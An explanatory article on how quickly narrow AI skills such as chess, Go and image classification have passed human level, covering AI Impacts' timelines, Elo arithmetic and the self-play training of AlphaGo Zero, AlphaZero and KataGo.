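# How quickly narrow AI skill can be improved to superhuman levels

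## What makes a skill narrow, and when is a machine superhuman at it?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the past seventy years have each done one thing, such as playing chess, steering a drone around a racecourse, or predicting how a protein folds. Researchers call this narrow AI, in contrast with general AI, which would handle most of the tasks that people can. Narrow skills have improved at very different speeds. Some systems went from random moves to playing better than any human within a day of training, while engineers have worked on driving for decades. Comparing these cases requires clear definitions, because "fast" can describe a training run or a whole field of research, and "superhuman" has at least four meanings.

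### Narrow and general skills

A narrow skill is competence at one bounded task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, reports a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which narrow systems do clearly scoped tasks, such as generating images or predicting protein structures, while general systems also do things like learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a scale of generality to a two-way split. A scale seems more accurate, because even single tasks vary in breadth. Driving, for example, involves far more kinds of situation than chess does.

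A general method can produce narrow skills. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate copy for each game, so the chess copy is no use at Go. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) regard this kind of specialisation as an advantage, because a system that devotes all its capacity to one task can usually become better at it than a system that must cover many. Their argument depends on resources being limited, so it presumably weakens as computing power grows.

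### How a machine learns noughts and crosses

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) described MENACE, a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. It had 287 boxes, one for each position that the opening player can meet, with rotations and mirror images counted as one. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square on the grid. To find MENACE's move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position and noted the colour of the bead that rolled to the front.

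The beads made up MENACE's **policy**, the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. In textbooks, the notation for a policy is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In MENACE, this probability was the share of beads in box s whose colour stood for move a. The opening box held four beads for each of three moves (a corner, a side square and the centre), so each move began with a probability of 4/12, or 33%.

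Michie gave MENACE a **reward**, or **objective**, after every game: the number that training pushes up. For a win, he added three beads of the chosen colour to each box that MENACE had used. For a draw he added one, and for a loss he removed the bead that had rolled out. If MENACE opened in the corner, a win raised the corner's share of the beads in the opening box to 7/15, or 47%, and a loss lowered it to 3/11, or 27%. This is **reinforcement learning**, training by trial in which actions that led to more reward become more likely.

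The result of a game does not reveal which move lost it. Michie reasoned that later moves probably contributed more to a loss, so he put fewer beads in the boxes for later turns. The opening box held four beads per move, the boxes for MENACE's second turn held three, those for the third held two, and those for the fourth held one. Removing one bead therefore changes little in the opening box but permanently eliminates the losing move from a fourth-turn box.

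Playing by hand was slow, so Michie and a programmer at the computer firm Ferranti wrote a version for the company's Pegasus 2 machine, which played both sides at about one game a second. The program was a **simulator**, which imitates a task so that trials can be run with little effort and faster than real time. Michie could let either side learn, or both. When both learned, the program practised against an opponent that improved along with it. This is a simple case of **self-play**, training in which a system's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Both sides reached a near-expert level after a few hundred games, which took only minutes.

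The program's results depended on its opponent. Against a side that moved at random, neither of two trial runs reached faultless play. Michie thought the rewards were too strong, so that the program settled on some moves too early and never fully corrected them. Michie also noted that random opponents are much harder to learn from than expert ones, because expert play covers only a small part of all possible games. A policy trained against experts therefore has little practice in the remaining positions.

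Using one box per position works for noughts and crosses but for little else, because games like backgammon have far too many positions (around 10^20 in backgammon's case). Later systems therefore replace the boxes with an artificial neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move. Unlike the matchboxes, the network can produce a sensible move in a position that never came up in training. The cycle of playing, scoring and adjusting stays the same.

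### Four meanings of "superhuman"

No machine can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because a careful adult never loses and even the best possible program can only draw. A machine can be superhuman only where it is possible to do better than the best human, and in some games it is possible to do much better. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player in history, who is good at chess only compared with other people and weak compared with current programs. The range of human skill, from beginner to champion, may be a small part of the range that is possible.

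People use "superhuman" for at least four different standards.

| Standard | Whom the machine must beat | Short name |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | An ordinary adult, usually untrained | Above average |
| Better than a trained professional | A typical person who does the task for a living | Professional level |
| Better than the best human on average | The champion, over many normal games | Superhuman |
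| Better than the best human who looks for weaknesses | A champion free to study the machine and set traps | Robustly superhuman |

The above-average standard is more meaningful for some tasks than for others. Almost no one can read a chest X-ray, so beating the average person at it is very little evidence of skill. CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia, did better than three of the four radiologists in its test, which puts it around professional level but below the best. In contrast, a large share of adults drive every day, so a program that drove better than the average driver could reduce road deaths.

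Morris and colleagues compare systems only with skilled adults, which excludes the untrained majority. In their scheme, as *Defining AI Agents* sets it out, a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system matches at least the 90th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms all of them. Percentiles are less informative near the top, because the gap in skill between the 99th percentile and the champion can be wide. Superhuman skill is also different from superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines as exceeding large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, so a program that beats everyone at Go falls far short of it.

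A program can be superhuman on average without being robustly superhuman. A commenter in an online forum thread, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, imagines a program that beats some opponent 95% of the time when the top human beats the same opponent 90% of the time. The program is better on average, but if the 5% of games it loses all pass through one kind of position, and the opponent can steer towards that position, the average is a poor predictor of the next match. The commenter adds that humans in tournaments tend to guard against this by choosing safer lines of play, whereas training puts less pressure on a program to do so as long as it is ahead.

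In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) make the idea testable. They call a Go program "human robust" if no opponent can lead it into game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. They also measure how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that beats the program, since a weakness matters less if finding it takes more computing power. A program can be superhuman without being human robust. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a Go expert on the research team learned to beat a range of superhuman programs without computer help.

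### Elo ratings

In two-player games the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A's rating minus player B's is d, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a lead of 400 points. Then 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is 0.909, so A should take about 91% of the points. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula does not distinguish between them. A lead of 200 points predicts 76%, and equal ratings predict 50%.

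A player's rating changes when results differ from the prediction. The new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant set by the chess body, 10 for top players. A player who is 400 points ahead gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. Ten wins therefore make up for one loss, which is the ratio that a 400-point lead predicts.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives Stockfish, the best chess program of July 2021, a rating of 3547, 665 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882. By the Elo formula, Stockfish should take about 98% of the points against Carlsen at his best. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful because a rating is valid only within the pool of players who produced it, and the strongest programs now earn theirs mostly by playing each other. Elo gaps also do not translate exactly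 from one game to another. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the scale compared with Go or shogi. Because Elo is an average over the opponents and positions that happened to come up, it can show that a program is superhuman but not that it is robustly so.

### Gains that do not come from learning

A chess program's rating can rise without any change to its rules for judging positions, because a faster computer lets it look further ahead before each move. Thompson and colleagues gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, compared with 246 in Go. If the relation is causal, a program should take about 80% of the points against an identical copy with a tenth of its computing power.

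Over the whole period, the computing power behind chess programs grew by about 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that comes to 34 of the 37.6 points the programs gained each year. Thompson and colleagues credit computing power with 88% of the variation in chess performance. This probably overstates hardware's share, because programming ideas improved over the same decades and a correlation cannot cleanly separate the two. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a modern chess algorithm on a single 1994-era personal computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer needed 480 specialised processors to beat him in 1997.

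Sensors can have a similar effect in physical tasks. A robot whose cameras locate a ball sooner than a human eye can has more time to respond, whatever its policy. People can also write skill in by hand. The 2016 version of Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, judged a position by adding up features that experts had chosen, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight:

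v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw,

where φ(s) is the list of features of position s and w the list of weights. Programmers set those weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Most of the learning behind such a program took place in its makers' heads, over many years.

### Two clocks

**Training time** is the hours or days that one training run takes once the method exists. **Development time** is the calendar years of research before a system reaches a given level.

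Even MENACE took both training and human design work, and the count of games measures only the training. The Pegasus program needed minutes of self-play. Before that, Michie had to invent the reward rule, and the first version for the computer was too strong. Michie then changed the program to score each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as a success for a side that had been losing and as a failure for a side that had been winning. The revised rule had three adjustable numbers, and Michie planned a second paper on the effects of varying them.

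AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, but the research behind machine chess took decades. Claude Shannon published the first paper on programming a computer for chess in 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue's victory and 67 before AlphaZero. So "it learned in four hours" and "it took fifty years" are both fair descriptions of machine chess. The four hours are the time a finished algorithm took to train a policy, while the fifty years cover the search for methods good enough to beat a champion and the wait for hardware fast enough to run them. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) calls AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, the culmination of decades of research by many people, who had to work out planning, sampling, deep learning and self-play before anyone could combine them.

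Training time also depends on how many chips run in parallel. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate practice games, so four hours of training used 20,000 chip-hours, which is more than two years of work for a single chip.

A short training run lets researchers try more ideas in a year, which should shorten development. A method that already works can also reduce the development time for the next skill to very little. Once AlphaZero's algorithm existed for Go, the same learning method could be used for chess and shogi, with only the rules of each game and another training run needed.

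The question is how long each clock runs for a bounded task with one objective, and what determines that time. An answer has to state the human standard it uses, since a system can pass the average person years before it passes the champion. It also has to include the hardware, since a training time in hours means little without the number of machines.

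## How many years did machines take to pass from beginner to champion?

The most systematic evidence on development time comes from AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical data on technological progress. For each of several skills, its researchers looked for the year a program first performed about as well as a human beginner and the year one first beat the best humans. The gap between those years is the time machines took to cross the **human range**, the span from a beginner to the best human. In chess, draughts and Go, this took three to five decades. Machines crossed the range faster in some later skills, and the estimates depend heavily on who counts as a beginner.

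### How AI Impacts dated each crossing

Chess has the best records, thanks to Elo ratings. Based on the dates in Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion. Grace takes 800 points as beginner level and dates the first program of that strength to 1957, the year of the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program. The rating of 800 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. For the end date, Grace used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, on which Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 points in 2006. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851.

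Chess programs took 40 years if the endpoint is Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats as the point where machines became superhuman. A later date seems better if the standard is beating the best human on average. Deep Blue won by only 3½ points to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, and Kasparov would have won the match if one of Deep Blue's wins had been a loss.

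From beginner level to Carlsen's peak of 2882, the average rate was

(2882 − 800) / 49 ≈ 42 Elo points a year.

A program that gains 42 Elo points in a year should score about 56% against last year's version, an edge that is hard to notice in one match.

There is less evidence for other games. For English draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts from around 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. It is unclear how well the program played. Part of the evidence that it was at least a beginner is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when the company showed it to shareholders. The count ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so it may only have equalled the best human.

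In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) dated beginner-level machine play of the video game StarCraft to 1998, the year it came out, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Korzekwa did not count the game's built-in computer opponent, because it has information that a human player lacks. The count ended in December 2018, when AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. Komincz ranked around 13th in that year's championship standings, so AlphaStar had reached a high professional level but not a superhuman one. AlphaStar also compares less well with people if the rules limit it to giving commands at human speed.

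Image classification went much faster. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. Five people without special training tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. In 2015 a Microsoft network reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of the best trained annotator on record. Machines therefore went from the untrained level to the best human level in three years, but people had worked on image classification since at least 1998, so reaching the untrained level took more than 14. The three years were also short because almost nobody practises ImageNet. An annotator who spent some time learning the categories sets a much lower standard than Carlsen does in chess.

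Machines have no recorded beginner phase in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that the first algorithm, in 1996, detected 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%, so the algorithm caught more disease but raised more false alarms. Google's system matched a group of eight ophthalmologists in late 2016. Johnson gives the interval as about ten years, although the two dates are twenty years apart. Matching experts on a fixed set of images is easier than working in a clinic. In Thailand, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a system performed as well as specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality.

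*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project that uses the same template, adds limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The program Loki played better than average in 1997, and Cepheus was practically unbeatable 18 years later, in 2015.

| Skill | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
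| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 by the dates |
| Limit hold'em poker | Above average, 1997 | Superhuman, 2015 | 18 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained human, 2012 | Trained human, 2015 | 3 |

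### Go before and after 2015

The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) concludes that programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987. Early programs had no ratings because they rarely entered human tournaments, so this date is based on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, and by contributors to a wiki for Go players.

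Go players measure differences in strength by handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though not steadily. In a series of challenge matches against strong teenage players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall during another three-year period.

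By 2015 the best programs were strong amateurs. The remaining steps came quickly:

- In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of five informal games at a faster pace.
- In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.
- In May 2017, a newer version won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.
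- In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned by self-play alone. It beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.
- In December 2017, DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero.

Three games are too few to show that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie on average, so Grace relied on the October result, in which AlphaGo Zero scored 89% against the May version. That score corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 363 points weaker than him, despite having beaten him three times in a row. On this evidence, programs took about three decades to go from beginner to strong amateur, and AlphaGo then went from the low professional range to beyond the best human in two years.

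### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

To decide whether an advance is a **discontinuity**, a sudden break from past progress, AI Impacts calculates how many years the advance would have taken at the old rate and subtracts the years it actually took. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 points a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The 200-point increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

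AI Impacts applied this method to 38 trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), mostly in technologies other than AI. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. Chess had none that large. Its most notable jump between 1984 and 2018 was four years, in 2008, when the Swedish association moved to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka took the lead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also found no jump of ten years for AlexNet, but it had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

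AI Impacts has not judged whether progress in Go was discontinuous. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* lists recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check, but Go is not among the group's 21 completed case studies. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group says it has not investigated a similar claim about AlphaZero.

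Just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, thought that AlphaGo was less of a jump than it seemed. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people wrote most rival programs. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, more than any earlier Go program that Brundage could find. On the smallest set-up that DeepMind reported, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware alone raised its Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength. For comparison, Ke Jie's rating in 2017 was about 3700, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

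Brundage also cites Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only about a year off. Progress slowed after 2011, so a forecast from 2014 would probably have given a later date and made AlphaGo look more sudden. AlphaGo was probably a few years ahead of the trend for small teams with small computers. Part of that lead came from spending, but how much is unclear because nobody had compared AlphaGo with its rivals on equal hardware.

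### How wide is the human range?

In January 2015, before any of AlphaGo's matches, Grace (2015) argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that machines usually cross the range of human ability slowly. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The clearest fast crossings were on especially easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic. Grace concluded that general AI would probably also need some time to progress from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher, because if many skills each improve slowly and at different times, their combination should not improve much faster.

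A common reply is that these ranges include people who have barely learned the rules. The range is narrower if it covers only what people can do after long training. With practice, a typical person could perhaps become a fairly strong amateur at Go, and an unusually weak trained player might be around ten stones weaker than the best professional. At one stone a year, machines would cross that gap in about ten years instead of thirty.

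In chess, too, the time machines took to go from human level to superhuman depends on which players count as human level. AI Impacts cites 1500 points for an average player and 2200 for professional level. At a steady 42 points a year, a machine would take 49 years to reach 2882 from beginner level, about 33 from the level of an average player and about 16 from that of the weakest professional.

For ImageNet, sources differ even on what counts as top human performance. AI Impacts used the annotator's 5.1% error rate as its high human standard. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same rate as average, and defines a beginner as making about twice as many errors and a superhuman program as making half as many. By those definitions, progress from beginner to superhuman took four years, from 2013 to 2017. The AI Impacts figure is similar, at three years, but covers a different range of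 progress.

The wide range seems right for someone who sees a program play like a novice and wonders how soon it will beat everyone. The narrow range is more useful to an employer comparing a program with trained staff, and it implies much less warning.

### Hardware and software

In making the 2015 argument, Grace cautioned that hardware might have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas better algorithms or more data might drive general AI. In a 2013 study, Grace had tried to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms in six areas: game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, logic problems, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or about a third to a half of the total. In chess and Go, hardware accounted for about half of the progress, though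 Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy.

Thompson and colleagues, in contrast, attributed about nine-tenths of the yearly gain in chess to computing power. Much of the disagreement is over how many Elo points each doubling of computing power adds. Thompson and colleagues measured 38% annual growth in computing power, which amounts to about 23 doublings between 1957 and 2006. Grace's comparisons of the same programs on different machines suggest 30 to 60 points per doubling, which would explain between a third and two-thirds of the 2,082 points from beginner to champion. Weaker programs gained more per doubling. In tests with the chess machine Belle in the 1970s, searching one level deeper added about 200 points and required about six times the speed. That comes to 77 points per doubling, which would raise hardware's share to about 85%.

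The true share is probably in between, because Belle's gains shrank above 2000 points. Software also contributed. On the same number of processors, the best chess program of 2013 was rated 256 points higher than the best of 2006.

Grace also considered whether AI could get more out of hardware than chess programs did. In people, brain size correlates at about one-third with intelligence, and doubling a brain's size is a change of about seven standard deviations. That suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, which Grace very roughly converts into 300 Elo points. Covering the whole range from beginner to champion would take seven doublings at 300 points each, compared with 35 to 70 doublings at 30 to 60 points each. Grace calls every step of this estimate problematic, but it shows how a method that scales better could cross the human range much faster than chess programs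 did.

### What the sample leaves out

Machines have gone from beginner to champion in only a short list of skills, most of them games. The original AI Impacts research prompt, quoted in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, covered skills "where machines have surpassed humans". This excludes skills in which machines still trail the best people after decades of work, so the average time from beginner to champion comes out too short. A researcher making the same list in 2014 would have left out Go. Grace adds that skills with clear measures may improve faster than those without, partly because developers aim at whatever they can measure.

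Other features of the sample make progress look slower than it might be today. Work on chess and draughts began in the 1950s, on computers far less powerful than later ones, and individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs before AlphaGo. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in one step. He also found that programs for Atari video games were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before most moved well past it. The time a program takes to go from beginner to champion therefore depends partly on when people start serious work on the skill.

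The crossings in the table get shorter over time, from 38 and 49 years for those that began in the 1950s to 3 years for the one that began in 2012. Faster hardware and larger budgets probably explain some of this, but so does the date of the studies. AI Impacts compiled most of them in 2020, so a skill at which machines reached beginner level in 2012 could be on the list only if they reached champion level within eight years.

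## How can a single training run reach superhuman play in hours or days?

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had trained for several months and learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play alone, surpassed that version after 36 hours. AlphaZero used nearly the same method to surpass Stockfish at chess in four hours. Both programs repeatedly search through possible moves to find better play than their neural network would choose by itself, then train the network to imitate the search.

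### The training loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built AlphaGo Zero around a single neural network. The network takes in a position s and has two outputs. One is p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The other is v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights are random at first, so p and v start out meaningless. Each cycle then has four steps:

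1. **Search.** The program looks ahead from the current position, using p and v to decide which lines of play to examine. The search produces a new list of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
2. **Play.** The program chooses a move from π and repeats the search for the other side, until the game ends.
3. **Score.** The rules determine the winner. Each position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
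4. **Train.** The program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The loss shrinks as v gets closer to the actual result z and p gets closer to π. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which makes π better.

The search itself is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move a in a position s, the tree stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that the search has reached through that move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest

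Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where k is a constant and the sum runs over all moves b in the position. Q favours moves that have worked out well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks with each visit. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the result goes into the average of every move along the path.

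AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves, π was each move's share of the visits, and after that the program played the most visited move. A quarter of the weight in P at the current position came from random noise, so that self-play sometimes tested moves the network rated poorly.

### One position through one cycle

In an example with invented numbers, a position has three legal moves, the search has made 25 visits, and k is 1. The square root of 25 is 5, so the exploration term for move B is 0.30 × 5 / 9 = 0.17.

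| Move | P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

B has the highest total, so the next simulation follows B. Suppose it reaches a new position that the network values at 0.48 for the player choosing the move. B's average rises to (8 × 0.30 + 0.48) / 9 = 0.32, and its visit count rises to 9.

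After 100 visits, the counts are 24 for A, 72 for B and 4 for C, so π is (0.24, 0.72, 0.04). The network had given A the highest probability, but the search visited B most. The program plays B and eventually wins, so z is +1. If the network's estimate for the position was v = 0.10, the first part of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second part, −π·log p, is 1.08, so the total loss is 1.89 before the penalty on weights.

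Suppose training later moves p to (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and v to 0.20. The loss falls to 0.64 + 0.89 = 1.53. The next search from this position starts with a higher probability for B, so it needs fewer visits to find that B is better and can use the rest to look further ahead. In practice, each update averages over 2,048 positions, so one position has very little effect.

Search remained important after training. In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, the finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network playing its most probable move without search had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

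### Why the loop is fast

The search must compute which position follows each move. In Go and chess, the rules determine this exactly, no matter how many moves ahead the search goes. With an approximate model of the game, small errors could build up over a long line of play, and the search might select moves that work only in the model.

A lost game also uses only computing time, and many games can run at once. If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, it takes 80 seconds at 0.4 seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run included 4.9 million games, which would take about 12 years if played one after another, so finishing in three days required running around 1,500 games at a time.

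The rules determine the winner, so no person has to judge the games. The search also provides a training signal for every position, whereas Michie's matchboxes learned only from the final result.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, because copies of the same program are evenly matched whether they play like novices or champions. A beginner who plays only champions loses almost every game, so the results give little information about which moves were better. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries 0.08 bits on average.

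Self-play training works the same way below and above human level, which is probably why programs pass that level so quickly. Human games can limit a program that learns to imitate them. Silver and colleagues tested this by training two identical networks, one through self-play and the other to predict human players' moves. The network trained on human moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves (54% correct against 49%), but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

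Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive and controlling territory. Much later, it learned ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human beginners study early. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver on how the program found the standard human corner sequences, then dropped some for its own variations, which top players now study.

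### Training times and hardware

AlphaZero made the method more general. It allowed for draws, did not rely on the symmetry of the Go board, and updated one network continually. AlphaGo Zero had used a new network for self-play only after it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the previous best. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) compares AlphaZero during training with Stockfish in chess, with Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, in shogi, and with the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Go.

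| Program | Game | Time to overtake the comparison program | Full run | Games in the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Go | 36 hours | 3 days | 4.9 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | Not stated | 40 days | 29 million |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| AlphaZero | Go | 30 hours | 13 days | 21 million in an earlier 34-hour run |

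After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It played on 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while the older version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the much stronger version from 2017, by 89 games to 11. This longer run provides the strongest evidence that AlphaGo Zero was better than every human.

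In chess, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, drew 839 and lost 6. It scored 57% of the points, which corresponds to a small lead of about 52 Elo. Stockfish was already far better than any human, so AlphaZero must have passed the human champion before the four-hour mark. Repeated training runs gave similar results, so the speed was not due to luck.

The 5,000 TPUs that played the practice games used about 5 chip-years for the nine hours of chess, about 7 for the twelve hours of shogi, and about 178 for the 13 days of Go. These figures leave out earlier tuning. Silver and colleagues chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run, and AlphaZero reused those settings for all three games.

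### Fast in hours, but not in games

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish about 43% of the way through its training steps. Silver and colleagues reported a total of 44 million games, which implies that it had played about 19 million by then, or 1,300 a second. A person who plays ten games a day for 30 years plays about 110,000. AlphaZero played about 170 times that many before it overtook Stockfish, taking less than a minute and a half for every 110,000 games.

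People also examine far fewer possibilities in each game than AlphaZero does. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, compared with tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for a traditional chess program.

Comparing AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games with one person's career is somewhat unfair, because human players also learn from books and teachers, which pass on what earlier generations found out. Silver and colleagues trace human knowledge of Go to millions of games played over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero's training looks less wasteful when compared with all of those games.

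Still, the method is fast mainly because its games are short and run in parallel. AlphaZero's 19 million chess games would take about 2,200 years if played one at a time at an hour each.

### The same strength with a fiftieth of the computing power

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) showed that much of the computation used by early systems was avoidable. Wu's program, KataGo, trained for 19 days on about 27 graphics chips (GPUs), or 1.4 GPU-years. It beat ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, in 239 of 400 games with equal amounts of search. ELF had trained on 2,000 GPUs of the same model for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo played 4.2 million training games, almost as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run, so it reduced computation mostly by using less per game and learning more from each one.

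One change KataGo made was to vary the amount of search, whereas AlphaZero searches equally hard on every move. Learning to predict the winner takes many games, because each game has only one result, but learning good moves takes deep searches. At the start of training, KataGo used 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and learned its policy only from the deep searches. That averages 225 simulations per move, so the same computing power produces well over twice as many games as using 600 on every move.

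KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board at the end of the game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, it can locate the mistake from a map of who owned each point, but not from the result alone.

Wu measured each technique by removing it in a two-day run and checking how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

| Technique | Speed-up |
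|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times |
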